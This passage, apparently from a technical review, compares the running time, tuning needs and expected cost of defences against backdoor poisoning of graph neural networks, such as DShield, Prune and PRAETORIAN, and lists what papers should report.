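GRAND takes 21 times as long as GNNGuard to train on PubMed, but about 1,900 times as long to tune. RUNG's estimated time is more than twice the benchmark's 120-hour limit, which is probably why it has no PubMed result. The paper's text describes RUNG as the slowest defence by a wide margin, but GCORN was slower on PubMed, Squirrel and Chameleon.

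Some tuning also needs information that an owner doesn't have. Yu and colleagues show the effect of DShield's threshold by plotting an F1 score, which combines precision with the share of poisoned nodes found. An owner can't compute that score without already knowing which nodes are poisoned. Yu and colleagues' example commands for Cora also use different settings for different attacks, and an owner who doesn't know the attack has no basis for choosing between them. One weight is 0.1 for UGBA and 0.01 for a mixture of UGBA and another attack, and the final model trains for 200 rounds in one case and 400 in the other.

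PRAETORIAN keeps four main settings fixed in all its standard tests, which is more realistic than changing them from test to test. The tests would have been stronger still if the researchers had chosen those values using graphs and attacks that they then left out of the results.

### A worked comparison of Prune and DShield

Which defence is cheaper depends on how often attacks occur and how much damage a successful one does. Let $N$ be the number of ordinary predictions over the life of a model and $e$ the error rate on them. Let $q$ be the probability that someone has poisoned the training graph, $M$ the number of triggered inputs if so, and $s$ the ASR. If an ordinary error costs 1 and a successful trigger costs $c$, the expected cost is

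$$C = Ne + qMsc$$

Yu and colleagues' results for UGBA on PubMed give $e = 14.62\%$ and $s = 66.85\%$ for Prune, and $e = 15.30\%$ and $s = 2.24\%$ for DShield. Suppose there are a million ordinary predictions and 1,000 triggered ones, and that a successful trigger does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error while a failed one does none. Suppose too that each defence is as accurate on a clean graph as on the poisoned one.

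| Probability of poisoning | Cost with Prune | Cost with DShield | Cheaper defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 146,869 | 153,022 | Prune |
| 10% | 152,885 | 153,224 | Prune |
| 20% | 159,570 | 153,448 | DShield |

DShield makes 6,800 more ordinary errors, but in a poisoned model it prevents about 646 successful triggers, equivalent to 64,600 ordinary errors at 100 errors per trigger. The two defences have the same expected loss when $q$ is 6,800 / 64,600, or about 10.5%. If a successful trigger counted as 1,000 errors instead of 100, the break-even value of $q$ would drop to about 1%.

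The result is sensitive to small errors in the data. The two accuracies differ by 0.68 points, with standard deviations of 0.29 and 0.42 over three runs. If the true difference were 0.3 points, the break-even probability, above which DShield is the better choice, would fall to 4.6%. The ASR on PubMed may also count nodes that already belonged to the target class. If so, Prune's ASR on the remaining nodes would be nearer 45%, and the break-even probability would rise to about 16%.

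Running time makes almost no difference here, because DShield's three extra minutes would cost about 10 cents at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. It matters more as a limit on how often an owner can retrain. An owner who retrains every minute can't use a defence that takes 179 seconds, but could use the 46-second version.

### What to report

Published running times rarely allow a direct ranking of defences. Ngo and colleagues used an NVIDIA A40 GPU with 44 GB of memory, but Yu and colleagues don't name their hardware. Software also affects speed. Using cuML alone made DShield four to seven times faster. Training time doesn't depend only on the number of nodes in a graph. GNNGuard took longer to train on Squirrel than on PubMed, which has almost four times as many nodes but only a fifth as many edges. Times also vary between runs. GCORN averaged 131 seconds on Squirrel, with a standard deviation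 of 134 seconds.

The table lists what a paper should report for each graph, attack and victim architecture. The entries are for OGB-arXiv under UGBA, with a GCN as the final model.

| What to report | DShield | PRAETORIAN |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned nodes | 160 | 565 |
| Accuracy, clean graph, no defence | 55.8% to 60.5% in other tests | 65.08% |
| Change in accuracy from the defence, clean graph | Not reported | −0.22 points |
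| Accuracy, poisoned graph, no defence | 59.65% | 65.97% |
| Accuracy, poisoned graph, with the defence | 58.32% | 65.91% |
| Honest nodes flagged, clean graph | Not reported | 3.2 on average |
| Precision, poisoned graph | Not reported | 100% |
| Running time | 1,205 s, or 181 s with cuML | 1,616 s, attack not stated |
| Peak memory | Not reported | 10.7 GB |
| Time per prediction | Not reported | Not in the main text |
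| Hardware | Not reported | Not in the main text |
| Tuning runs, and the data used to choose settings | Not reported | Not in the main text |

Neither timing table above includes the time needed to train an undefended model on the same machine. With that baseline, a reader could compare how many times longer each defence takes, even when the papers used different hardware.
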